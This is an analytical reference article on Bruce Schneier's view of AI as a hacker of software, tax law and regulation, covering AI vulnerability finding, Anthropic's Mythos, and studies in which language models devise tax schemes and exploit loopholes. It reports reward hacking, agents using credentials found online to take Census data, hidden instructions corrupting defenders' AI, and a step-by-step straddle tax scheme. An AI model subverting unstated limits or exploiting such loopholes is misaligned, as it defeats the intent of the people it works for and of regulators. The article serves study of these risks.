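# Bruce Schneier on AI as a Hacker of Software, Law and Society

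## What Crypto-Gram is, and what Schneier means by a hack

Bruce Schneier is an American security technologist, a fellow and lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, and the designer of the encryption algorithms Blowfish and Twofish. Since May 1998 he has published *Crypto-Gram*, a free newsletter sent on the 15th of every month. It had 457 subscribers by the end of its first day and nearly 99,000 ten years later, according to Schneier's *Crypto-Gram Tenth Anniversary Issue* (2008). In October 2004 he added a blog, Schneier on Security. He told the interviewer in *Bloggers on Blogging* that he did so because his monthly essays were old news by the time other bloggers could link to them. He now writes for the blog first, and *Crypto-Gram* is a monthly digest of its posts.

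The newsletter's subject has widened along with his career. The masthead of the first issue of *Crypto-Gram* (1998) described the newsletter as commentary on "cryptography and computer security", and the current one reads "security: computer and otherwise". Much of the wider coverage is now about AI. Judging by the titles in the contents lists, about 110 of some 260 items from January to November 2026 are about AI, including nine of the 19 in the November issue. The rest include items on licence-plate cameras, phone surveillance, spyware and conventional software flaws.

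Much of this AI coverage draws on Schneier's argument that AI systems will find and use the flaws in any system of rules, from computer code to tax law, faster than anybody can repair them. He first set it out at length in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, and then in a book, *A Hacker's Mind*. In 2021 he called a world full of AI hackers a science-fiction problem, though "not a stupid science-fiction problem". In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), an essay that grew out of a speech at the DEF CON hacker conference that August, he says the trends are "starting to happen now".

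### The definition

Schneier defines "hack" in two ways in the 2021 report. The first is a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts the system's rules or norms "at the expense of some other part of that system". The second is anything a system allows that its designers neither intended nor foresaw. The second definition is much broader, because a hack doesn't have to be clever or leave anyone worse off. Most of his examples fit the first, since one party gains and another loses.

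Hacking in either sense differs from cheating, because a hacker follows the rules while defeating their purpose. Many of Schneier's examples come from sport. In a conversation at the Canada School of Public Service, *Exploring AI and Democracy, with Bruce Schneier* (2026), he describes a Formula One team that turned up in the 1970s with a six-wheeled car. When the other teams objected, the team pointed to the rulebook, which didn't specify the number of wheels because nobody had imagined it would need to. The sport then changed the rule to require four.

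The line between a hack and an innovation is less clear. In the report, Schneier writes only that hacks are clever "but not the same as innovations", without explaining the difference. The most likely explanation is the clause about expense. Whoever first curved the blade of a hockey stick got faster and more accurate shots but made the game more dangerous for everyone on the ice. If the curve had only made hockey better, hardly anyone would call it a hack. But Schneier concedes in the Canadian conversation that sports sometimes allow such tricks and the game changes around them, so a hack can become ordinary play.

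When Schneier says that hackers follow the rules, he means the rules of the system they are hacking, which may or may not be the law. He recounts that in 2017 the Chinese military used a flaw in a software package called Apache Struts to get into the credit bureau Equifax, and over four months took personal data on 147 million people. This was a crime, but he still counts it as a hack because the software's rules allowed the break-in. In his tax examples, the law itself is the system, so a hack that follows its rules is legal.

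### Bug, vulnerability, exploit, patch

Schneier applies the word "hack" to tax because a tax code works somewhat like a program, in that it takes a year's financial information as input and produces an amount owed as output. He also borrows four terms from computer security. A bug is a mistake in how someone specified or wrote the system. A vulnerability is a bug that a person can deliberately use to gain an advantage. An exploit is a working method of using the vulnerability, and a patch is a change that removes it.

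A tax example in Schneier's report shows how a bug differs from a vulnerability. Congress passed the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 so hastily that parts of the text were handwritten. By Schneier's account, a typo in it put military death benefits into the wrong category of income, and bereaved families got surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. The typo was a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody could use it to pay less tax.

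The second example is a tax avoidance scheme called the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich". A technology company assigns its intellectual property to a foreign subsidiary, then uses a combination of Irish and Dutch companies to move the profits to a place with little or no tax. The vulnerability lay in how the tax laws of several countries fitted together rather than in any single statute, and the chain of subsidiaries was the exploit. Many software vulnerabilities arise in the same way. Schneier writes that Google and Apple were among the companies that used the scheme. He also cites an estimate that US companies avoid nearly $200 billion of tax in a year, but that figure covers tax avoidance in general, so it gives little indication of what this scheme cost.

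Lobbyists deliberately get some loopholes written into bills, sometimes without the sponsoring legislator's knowledge. These loopholes fit Schneier's definition of a hack badly because somebody intended them. He instead says that the lobbyist has hacked the process that makes tax law, much as a programmer who plants a secret way into a product has hacked the process that makes software.

Schneier himself says the comparison with software is less apt when it comes to patching. Tax loopholes can be patched quickly. The 2017 tax act capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018, and taxpayers considered paying their 2018 bills in 2017. Before the year ended, the Internal Revenue Service ruled that this would not work in most cases. More often, it is unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax authority should act, and the repair takes years, whereas Microsoft issues patches every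 month.

### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

By this definition, hacking is far older than computers, but Schneier's report argues that computers make it a cause for alarm by changing its speed, scale and scope. Speed turned the old activity of buying and selling shares into high-frequency trading, which the designers of the early markets never planned for. Automation increases scale by letting systems grow and letting people repeat one trick with almost no extra effort. By scope, Schneier means that computers are now everywhere, including in decisions about bail, loans and jobs, so a new kind of hack can appear in almost any part of life.

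Schneier calls this "a difference in kind" because of its effect on the people who do the patching. Human hackers need expertise, time and luck, and they worry about punishment and reputation. The institutions that deal with loopholes developed around the pace of human hacking. A tax authority can rule on one clever scheme in December, but it has no procedure for several hundred.

Schneier's 2021 examples were weaker than his reasoning. He acknowledges that high-frequency traders were running strategies that people had written. To illustrate scale, he used DoNotPay, an automated service that had helped overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets in cities like London and New York. It is debatable whether this was a hack, because an appeals process exists so that drivers can get bad tickets overturned, and the service mostly made appealing easier.

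A fourth word, sophistication, had joined the list by February 2023, when Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* described Schneier's fear of AIs that exploit flaws with superhuman "speed, scope, scale, and sophistication". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports the same four from the November 2026 issue of *Crypto-Gram*. Schneier had already expressed the idea in 2021, when he wrote that AI systems would go down paths more complex than people can keep in mind. AIs could increase the speed, scale and scope of hacking using tricks that people already know. Sophistication is the boldest of the four claims because it means tricks that people would not have found, and perhaps could not follow once they saw them, so only new hacks can count as evidence for it.

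### Told to hack, or hacking by accident

In the report, Schneier distinguishes AI that finds hacks itself from AI that people use to hack other people.

The first half of that pair depends on treating the human mind as another system, with mental shortcuts that evolved for life in small family groups and that a skilled persuader can exploit. Schneier cites an experiment in which researchers used a text-generation program to submit 1,000 comments to a government consultation on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The administrators believed the comments came from real citizens until the researchers told them otherwise and asked for the comments to be removed. In another study, at Georgia Tech in 2016, all 26 participants followed a robot guide in a simulated emergency, minutes after watching it navigate badly. In both cases, people devised the deception and used the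 technology only to carry it out.

Schneier also distinguishes two ways an AI might discover hacks. Someone might give it the world's tax codes and ask for profitable loopholes. Or someone might give it an ordinary goal, and it might reach that goal by subverting a rule, unasked and unnoticed. Researchers call the small-scale version of this second kind reward hacking. Schneier thinks both are dangerous but the accidental kind is worse, "because we might never know it happened". He wrote that in 2021 and repeated it almost word for word in 2026.

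Schneier argues that people never state a goal in full. Someone who asks a colleague for a cup of coffee does not need to rule out buying a plantation or snatching a cup from a stranger, because the colleague already knows not to do these things. An AI system may not account for these unstated limits, or may not weigh them as a person would, so it may choose a solution that meets the stated goal and defeats the unstated ones. Because the result looks like success and it is hard to see how the system reached it, nobody has much reason to look further.

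Schneier gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. The trick went unnoticed for years, even though the engineers who wrote it knew what it did. If an AI found the same solution while tuning an engine, there would be no engineer who knew about the cheat and felt guilty.

That is a reasonable worry, but the Volkswagen case also gives a reason to worry less. Scientists at West Virginia University exposed the company's secret by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, without a confession or a look at the code. The same test would catch the cheating if an AI had devised it. It is also difficult to rank dangers by how hard they are to detect, because a hack whose effects are too subtle for anyone to notice may be doing great damage or very little, and it leaves no record to show which.

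Schneier does not always hold to the ranking. In September 2026, between the DEF CON speech and the essay that came out of it, he wrote in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026) that he was "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about the technology acting on its own. The two views are compatible if the September remark is about cyberattacks at present and the ranking is about every kind of rule system over the longer run, but they suggest different priorities for policymakers.

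### A subjective definition, and an appeal to Gödel

Schneier acknowledges that his definition of a hack is subjective. It depends on what a system's designers intended, which can be hard to establish. A tax code has hundreds of authors who wanted different things, and a provision that one senator regards as a loophole may be the reason another voted for the bill. A fund manager may see an innovation where a regulator sees a hack. Any count of the hacks an AI has found therefore depends partly on someone's judgement of what the rules were meant to do.

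Schneier also uses the word inconsistently. He calls Volkswagen's trick a hack, although it broke the law and so counts as a cheat by his own definition. In the September post he uses the word more narrowly, complaining that the press now calls almost anything off-script "hacking". One of his examples is a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's agents had taken data from the US Census Bureau's website with login details they found online. "So no actual hacking," he comments. That is reasonable if hacking means breaking into a computer, as it does in everyday use, but the agents arguably did hack the site in the wider of his two 2021 senses, which covers anything a system allows but its designers did not intend.

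Schneier also claims that every system of rules has exploitable flaws. He cites the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who proved, in Schneier's summary, that all mathematical systems are either incomplete or inconsistent. "I believe this is true ..." Schneier adds, and he concludes that systems will always be exploitable. In the Canadian conversation he draws the comparison more loosely, saying that any set of rules is insufficient, "kind of like Gödel's theorem".

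Gödel's theorem is narrower than that. It covers only formal systems that can express the basic arithmetic of whole numbers and whose axioms a mechanical procedure could list. If such a system never contradicts itself, its language contains some statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Plenty of mathematics falls outside the theorem. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for instance, is both consistent and complete. The theorem also doesn't apply to a tax code, which is not a set of axioms for arithmetic.

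Even if the theorem did apply here, an undecidable statement would not by itself be an opportunity. An exploit needs a situation that the rules handle badly, a person who can bring it about, and a gain for that person. The military typo met the first condition but not the last. In noughts and crosses, the rules settle every possible position and leave no loophole on the board. A player can always distract the opponent, but counting that as a hack expands the system to include the opponent's attention. If the system can be expanded until a gap appears, no counterexample can refute the claim that everything can be hacked, and the claim then tells us little about noughts and crosses.

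The coffee example is better support than Gödel because it explains why people who write rules leave things out. The long record of hacks in sport, finance and legislatures is also better support, though it omits systems that nobody hacked.

Law also has a defence that software lacks, because a judge can reject a clever reading of a statute, while a processor carries out whatever the code permits. In *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026), Schneier quotes researchers in Germany who used language models to search for legal vulnerabilities. They found many, but they also write that "courts absorb most exploits through interpretation". In his 2021 report, Schneier argues that loose norms are easier to hack than rigid rules because they are open to interpretation. Later in the report, he calls ambiguity a near-term defence against AI hacking, since a machine would need the rules in a form it could compute.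 Both claims could be true in 2021, but the second is weaker now that language models can read a statute as written.

None of this refutes the warning, because it doesn't depend on Gödel. It requires only that large bodies of rules with many interacting parts usually contain some profitable flaws, and that AI makes those flaws much easier to find. The Double Irish is decent evidence for the first claim. The second is an empirical question that people have tested most in software.

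## Software flaws: does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Schneier has nearly always said that AI will help defenders more in the end. Since 2018, he has changed his view of how dangerous the years before that will be and which part of the defenders' work will hold them back.

### From the 2018 essay to the 2025 warning

Schneier was at his most optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018). He argued that attackers had long held the advantage on the internet because of how each side divided its work between people and computers. Computers can repeat an attack millions of times in moments. People are slow and get bored, but they can tell a real attack from a false alarm and work out what an intruder is after. Defence relied more on people for this kind of work, so human slowness hurt it more. If AI took over the work, defence would gain more than attack,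 even if both sides had the same technology.

The argument assumes that attackers were not very short of labour themselves. Figures in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by the security researcher Timothée Chauvin, suggest that they were. About 4,000 of the flaws published in 2025 were rated critical, while the US cybersecurity agency added only about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Chauvin thinks attackers mostly lacked the time to exploit the rest. If he is right, their lack of time had been protecting everybody, and cheap automated labour removes that protection.

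By the time of his 2021 Belfer Center report, Schneier expected a dangerous transition before any lasting benefit to defenders. A company could use AI to find flaws in its own code and fix them before release, so software vulnerabilities might eventually disappear. But attackers could run the same AI on all the software already in use, much of which would never be patched. The technology was still weak. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, had held a contest for programs that attacked and patched software without human help. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams and came last. Schneier forecast that AI would be beating people at this within a decade.

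The speed of progress alarmed him well before then. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), written with Heather Adkins of Google and the security entrepreneur Gadi Evron, he reported that seven teams' systems had found 54 flaws in a new DARPA contest, using four hours of computing. The AI company XBOW had also topped the US leaderboard of HackerOne, which pays people who report flaws. Neither result came from a direct match against human teams, and DARPA had planted the 54 flaws, but both are far better than last place. Criminals were using AI too, in one case to run an entire extortion campaign, from reconnaissance to the ransom letter. Schneier, Adkins and Evron wrote that the balance already favoured attackers and that these developments "threaten to tip the scales completely".

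They also sketched, in what they called speculation, four overlapping phases in which defence might catch up. First, AI tools would let far more people look for flaws. Then organisations would continuously search their own systems as a routine operation, which the authors called "VulnOps". Later, the search would become a built-in step in writing software, and AI would repair flaws before release. In the last phase, customers would patch software they had bought without waiting for the vendor, which raises the question of who pays when a customer's patch breaks the product.

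### Instant software and its five unknowns

Six months later, Schneier tried to take an optimistic view in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026). "Instant software" is his name for programs that an AI writes on demand and that the user may delete afterwards. Attackers usually can't get a copy to study, and a flaw in a program that lasts an afternoon is worth little to them. But AI-written code was generally full of flaws at the time, and he expected a lot of instant software to stay on networks for years. He wrote that whether attackers or defenders win depends on five things that nobody yet knew.

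One question is how well AI can find flaws in commercial software whose source code is secret. Schneier believes AI will soon need only a copy of the finished product to do this, which would leave commercial programs about as exposed as open-source ones. Another question is how much better AI will get at writing secure code. It learned from huge amounts of bad code, but tools that find flaws can also help train tools that avoid them.

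The third unknown is how quickly AI can write reliable patches and how quickly customers will install them. Schneier doubts that patching will be as easy to automate as finding flaws, because a patch must fix one thing without breaking others. His earlier *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) gives some encouraging evidence. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, accepted a patch that the AI had proposed for five of the twelve flaws. Experts had examined the library for more than two decades, and three of the flaws dated from 1998 to 2000.

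The fourth is how many flaws there are, how hard the subtle ones are to find, and how well attackers co-operate. An attacker can use one discovery against many targets, whereas defenders get the same advantage only if they share what they find. The last is whether attackers can corrupt the defenders' own AI, for example by hiding instructions in material it reads. Schneier thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever solve this problem. It is the hardest of the five for an optimist to answer, because a self-repairing network gives its AI permission to change everything.

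### Mythos and Project Glasswing

That same month, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing to repair their own software first. Mythos was better at writing exploits than Anthropic's previous flagship, turning flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks where the older model had managed two. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Mythos for defence, finding 271 flaws and fixing them.

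Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. The security company Aisle had found the same vulnerabilities with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. By June he was writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws was "just not true".

Aisle's result doesn't show that much. It covers finding flaws but not turning them into attacks, a distinction Schneier drew in April. Aisle was also replicating published discoveries, which is easier than searching unfamiliar code because it knew there was something to find. In another analysis, which Schneier cited in May, the smaller model needed more help from its user. But in the same May post, Schneier reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's generally available GPT-5.5 comparable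 to Mythos at finding flaws. So if Mythos had a lead in finding flaws, Anthropic could not protect it for long by keeping the model private.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (April 2026), Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie criticized Anthropic for publishing its Mythos model's successes without the rate of false alarms. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with 89% of the 198 severity ratings they reviewed, but other models that catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing flaws in correct code. A tool that produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funding to give academic and civil-society researchers access.

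Anthropic supplied part of the missing figure in May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reviewers, mostly from six outside firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, so Mythos often overstated their severity. These are good results for a flaw-finding tool, but the review falls short of the audit that Schneier and Lie asked for, because Anthropic worked with the reviewers and published only totals.

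The other dispute is about repairs. In his June post, Schneier complained that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data looked "fishy". Anthropic's count supports the first claim for open-source software. Of the 530 high or critical flaws it had reported to maintainers by 22 May, 75 (14%) had been patched. Anthropic gave three reasons for this: many reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

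Those reasons are plausible, and the figures are less mysterious than "fishy" suggests. Mythos had flagged 6,202 open-source flaws as high or critical, and Anthropic had reported fewer than one in ten of them. Most of the rest were waiting for a person to check them and write them up. Anthropic also said that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only finished patches. Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. Customers of another Anthropic tool, using a publicly available model, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

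### Sorting systems by whether anyone can repair them

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (April 2026), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan offered a way to predict such differences. They asked how easily someone can verify that a suspected flaw in a system is real, and how easily someone can patch it.

Flaws in a web application that runs in the cloud on standard components may be hard to find, but its operator can confirm them and release a fix quickly. Phones and browsers are similar. Flaws in an internet-connected fridge or an industrial controller are also easy enough to confirm, but the maker may rarely issue updates, or the device may be unable to accept them. Large cloud platforms have the opposite problem, because their flaws are harder to confirm. With thousands of services interacting, an engineer may be unable to tell whether anyone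 could exploit a suspicious piece of code.

The advice depends on the type of system. A fridge should be protected by a strict, regularly updated firewall instead of connecting freely to the internet. Each part of a cloud platform should have only the access it needs and should keep records that let engineers trace what happened. Schneier and Raghavan expected defenders to win "eventually, probably", after perhaps a few years of constant hacks. This claim is narrower than the one from 2018 because it depends mainly on systems that people can check and patch.

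### A worked example

A calculation made for this reference, not taken from Schneier, shows why patching matters so much. It builds on Chauvin's point that attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have not. The two sides rarely find the same flaws when both search a small part of a huge body of code, which helps attackers, but they find mostly the same ones when both search nearly all of it.

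Suppose some software has N flaws, and each side independently finds a share p of them. Defenders write a patch for everything they find, and a share s of systems install the patches. Attackers then know N × p flaws. Any one of these is useless on a particular system if defenders found it too and the system has the patch, which has a probability of s × p. So on the average system attackers can use N × p × (1 − s × p) flaws. With N = 1,000:

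| Share each side finds (p) | All systems patch (s = 1) | 90% patch (s = 0.9) | Half patch (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 275 | 375 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 108 | 500 |

If every system installs patches, the number of usable flaws is highest when AI is moderately good and returns to its starting level when AI is excellent. This is a simple version of Schneier's dangerous transition. But the peak comes at p = 1/(2s), so if half of systems or fewer install patches, the number of usable flaws never falls as AI improves.

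Chauvin guesses that Mythos and earlier tools together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined. If attackers and defenders each find 75% of the flaws, attackers could use about 188 if everyone patches and 469 if half do. The best argument for Project Glasswing is that a head start helps defenders a great deal while it lasts. If defenders find 75% and attackers only 10%, the 188 drops to 25.

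The example is crude, leaving out some effects that help defenders and others that help attackers. Two sides using the same AI model would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. But attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was, so systems that haven't installed it become less safe than before. Allowing for this raises the middle figure in the last column from 375 to 500. The example also assumes that defenders patch whatever they find, but Anthropic's backlog shows that this can be far from true.

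### Is it easier to fix or to exploit?

Schneier has given two answers to this question. In his first post on Anthropic's Mythos AI, on 13 April 2026, he wrote that finding flaws to fix them is easier for AI than finding and exploiting them, which gave defenders an advantage for now. On 14 May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he wrote that "finding and exploiting is easier than finding and fixing", and expected the short term to be more dangerous.

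The two statements conflict less once the work is split into stages. In April he compared finding a flaw with both finding it and writing an exploit, so the first task was bound to be easier. In May he was thinking about systems that nobody can or bothers to patch, so his "fixing" included writing the repair and getting it installed. Discovery can be easier than exploitation, and exploitation can still be easier than getting a patch onto every machine. He had also warned in April that the defenders' advantage would probably shrink.

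His conclusions are harder to reconcile. If finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until a patch is installed, the April comparison never showed that defenders were ahead. The May version is the better guide to the near future, and a serious Linux flaw that spring supports it. The main Linux project had a fix on 1 April, and researchers published the flaw with a working exploit on 29 April. But Schneier's blog recorded on 12 May that Linux distributions were still sending the fix to their users.

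Chauvin adds a stage of attack that patches don't address. Breaking into a live network also takes patient human work, and attackers have ignored many poorly defended targets that weren't worth the effort. AI agents could make those targets worth attacking. Chauvin expects this to favour attackers for a long time, even after the number of undiscovered flaws starts to fall.

### Autumn 2026

By November 2026, Schneier was describing AI systems that find and exploit flaws in code largely on their own. The number of flaws being found had grown enormously, and Microsoft's September update fixed about 972, up from a then-record 570 two months earlier. In *Microsoft's Patching*, Schneier (2026) called this a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He predicted that the monthly number of fixes would keep rising, then fall as AI ran out of flaws to find. He also noted that AI can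 work backwards from a patch to an exploit, so users now need to install updates immediately.

In *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026), posted on 2 November, Schneier quoted a social media comment that the past month had produced 3% of all the critical software flaws ever found, and that the year was on course for about 100,000 more flaws. "Yes. It is a new world out there," he replied. The 100,000 would be about double the 48,000 that Chauvin gives for 2025. But a count of discoveries can't show whether attackers or defenders are winning, because it includes both flaws that defenders have fixed and flaws that attackers are using.

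On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had also found weaknesses in cryptography itself, rather than in the programs that use it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reported that both companies were nevertheless speeding up their move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

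Schneier had commented on the rumours beforehand in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), stressing the difference between a result that astonishes researchers and one that lets somebody read real traffic, since cryptographers design algorithms to survive some breakthroughs. Three days later, in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he was surprised that the US National Security Agency wanted such a fast switch to algorithms that are all relatively new. Replacing an algorithm is a very slow kind of patch, because every product that uses it has to change.

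The autumn also brought a test of Schneier's warning about speed. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), posted in September, he wrote, quoting the open-source developer Anil Madhavapeddy, that "a mere rumor" is enough for an AI agent to find an exploit. Madhavapeddy's own agents had found one from a rough idea of the problem, before the patch was public. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw quiet until a patch is ready, but this gives little protection if a hint is enough to find an exploit.

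In October the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Installing the update was the only way to secure a server, and Schneier relayed the maintainers' advice to do so at once. Somebody had already demonstrated a working exploit for one of the standard ways of running PHP.

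An exploit that exists by the time users hear of the patch fits Schneier's warning, but it is weak evidence that AI was responsible for the speed, because skilled people could write exploits quickly before AI. A few weeks with little visible attack activity after a patch would be weak evidence against him, because he expected in his April essay that some attackers would use their most valuable flaws sparingly to avoid being noticed.

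## Loopholes in tax, law, finance and politics

Schneier expects AI to do more harm through law than through software. In a *Guardian* essay in May 2026, he wrote that the results would be "much worse than insecure computers", because tax loopholes cost governments revenue and regulatory loopholes let powerful people skirt the rules. There is much less evidence for law than for software, although researchers have now tried AI on tax shelters, simulated regulations and German law.

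### The argument and its 2021 forecasts

According to Schneier's 2021 report, US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000. Like a program, the tax code turns inputs into outputs, and much of its complexity comes from the way its rules interact. Thousands of lawyers and accountants already search it for loopholes, and Schneier compares them to "black-hat" security researchers, who look for flaws to exploit. An AI could search far more combinations of rules than any adviser can keep in mind, and could do so across several countries' tax codes at once.

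Legislatures would not get any faster, and they often take years to make fixes that a software vendor could make in days. In 2021 Schneier gave the example of the typo about military death benefits, which he said Congress had still not fixed after almost four years. Congress had in fact repealed the provision in December 2019, though it still took two years to correct a mistake that nobody defended.

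Schneier expected AI to find loopholes in finance first, because financial rules are designed to be easy to compute. Someone could give an AI live financial data, the world's laws and a news feed, and tell it to make as much legal profit as possible. He guessed that this was not far off and that people might never understand some of the hacks it found. He said there might be dozens of unknown tax loopholes or thousands, and that the world would probably find out within a decade. He expected AI to hack the legislative process much later, because it would first have to model how people behave in groups. He wondered whether an AI could independently discover gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral boundaries to favour a party.

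The *Guardian* essay repeats the tax forecast with more confidence but no better numbers. Schneier asks whether AIs will find ten loopholes, a hundred or a thousand, and answers, "We have no idea." He is also "confident" that the major investment banks are already running such searches in secret, but he offers no evidence. Banks have the money, the tax lawyers and a reason to keep quiet, but they would be just as quiet if they had tried it and found little.

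In Schneier's account, the AI would propose many schemes, including plenty that fail, and lawyers and accountants would pick out the good ones, justify them and sell them to wealthy clients. So the AI could be unreliable, as long as it produced enough good schemes to make the checking worthwhile.

### The ambiguity barrier

In 2021 Schneier thought law had some temporary protection from AI hacking. Before an AI could look for hacks, somebody would have to put the rules into a form it could compute, set it a goal, and give it feedback on its performance. The game of Go meets all three conditions. Tax law contains formulas but also ambiguous language that is hard to turn into code, so he predicted "full employment for tax lawyers" for the foreseeable future.

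This and his claim that loose rules are easier to hack can both be true only if ambiguity creates loopholes that people read well enough to find but AI doesn't. That was roughly the case in 2021, so the protection came from a weakness in the AI of the time.

One way past the barrier is to translate statutes into code. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles let virtual agents explore a formal model of the law and treated unusually profitable sequences of actions as possible tax schemes. But the translation takes so much work that the method may never cover more than a small part of a tax system.

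Language models can work from the text of the law without anyone first translating it into code. In December 2022, three researchers predicted that AI would soon devise tax strategies this way. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) wrote, "That day has arrived."

This removes the first of Schneier's conditions but leaves the problem of feedback. A researcher who suspects a software flaw can run an exploit on a copy of the program and see immediately whether it works, but a tax adviser has no similar way to test a scheme. The tax authority may never audit the client, and if it does, a judge may take years to rule. The judge may also be deciding for the first time what the provision means, in which case the AI had no settled answer to find.

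A taxpayer can, however, profit from a loophole that is not valid. US law distinguishes a correct strategy from one that merely has a "reasonable basis" in the legal texts. A taxpayer who discloses a strategy with only a reasonable basis may avoid penalties even if a court would reject it. Many such strategies never reach a court, so the courts' power to reject them only partly protects the treasury.

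### An experiment on tax shelters

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) describes the experiment behind the three researchers' announcement. The researchers assembled 36 known US tax strategies, most from the Internal Revenue Service's public list of abusive transactions. The IRS keeps its public descriptions vague to avoid publishing instructions, so an expert spent at least nine hours reconstructing and checking each strategy.

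For each strategy, the researchers gave two AI models the taxpayer's circumstances, the goal and the relevant extracts from the law, and asked for a plan. A tax expert scored the 72 plans from 0 to 3. A plan could earn full marks without resembling the known strategy, as long as it worked under the law supplied and made commercial sense. OpenAI's o1-preview got full marks on 11 of its 36 plans, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on 7.

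One of o1-preview's 11 plans appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which several parties pool their investments, and a straddle, a pair of bets arranged so that one gains what the other loses. In an invented example, each bet moves by $100 and the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund. The fund sells the losing bet, and $90 of the loss goes to the taxpayer. The other members then put in enough money to cut the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning bet, and only $10 of the gain goes to the taxpayer. The fund breaks even, yet the taxpayer can report an $80 loss. Congress restricts using straddles to claim losses early, but the plan avoids this rule by closing both bets in the same year.

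The expert gave this plan full marks, but in the later article Blair-Stanek and colleagues called it "probably a loser in court" and said it was likely to be a type of transaction that taxpayers must report. The two verdicts are only partly comparable, because the mark covered only the extracts in the prompt, while a US court can also disregard a transaction that serves no real purpose beyond saving tax. The plan is good evidence that a language model can combine existing rules in a new way, but it does little to show that governments are about to lose money.

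The experiment also left out the hardest part of Schneier's scenario. The researchers gave the models the relevant pages, whereas Schneier imagines an AI finding them among 70,000 pages. On the other hand, both models date from 2024 and made only one attempt at each problem. A bank could now run a much stronger model thousands of times, so the low success rates are weak evidence of what is possible today.

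Models did worse at checking tax strategies than at inventing them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that it would certainly fail, then asked newer models whether it would still at least arguably achieve its goal. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the 36 altered strategies, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. A tax expert would have accepted none. When the newer models graded some of the AI-written plans, their grades also agreed poorly with the expert's. Schneier raised the same false-alarm problem about Anthropic's Mythos, but it is worse here because there is no quick test. Until the models get better at checking, somebody has to pay specialists, many of whom charge over $1,000 an hour, to go through the output.

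### Rediscovering loopholes in simulated rules

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built a simulator to supply the missing feedback. They wrote 72 miniature rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations that the authorities had later amended to close loopholes. They removed those amendments and trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, to maximize its score, without asking it to look for loopholes. The model wrote a plan in ordinary English, and a second AI turned the plan into actions and calculated the score. Each time a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it before the next round.

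On the 32 real cases, the model's plans exploited the loopholes behind 61% of the amendments, and 91% of its strategies matched at least one amendment. One case rewarded a traveller for flying cheaply. The model recommended "hidden-city" tickets, where the passenger books a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination, then skips the last leg. It also advised taking only hand luggage and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. This plan matched nine of the ten rules that the researchers had removed.

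These tricks are well known, and the model may have read about them before the experiment began. A comparison in the paper supports this. When the researchers sampled the original model the same number of times, without further training, it recovered 54% of the amendments. On 20 rule systems set in invented worlds, the untrained model outperformed the trained one, 61% to 52%. So most of the ability was already there, and the training added less than the headline figure suggests. This matters more for theories of how AI learns to misbehave than for regulators, who face the same loopholes either way.

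Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage. The simulator stands in for the tax inspectors, judges and competitors who would respond to a real scheme, and an AI model assessed whether each plan matched an amendment. Its assessments agreed with those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, so poor matching probably doesn't explain the result.

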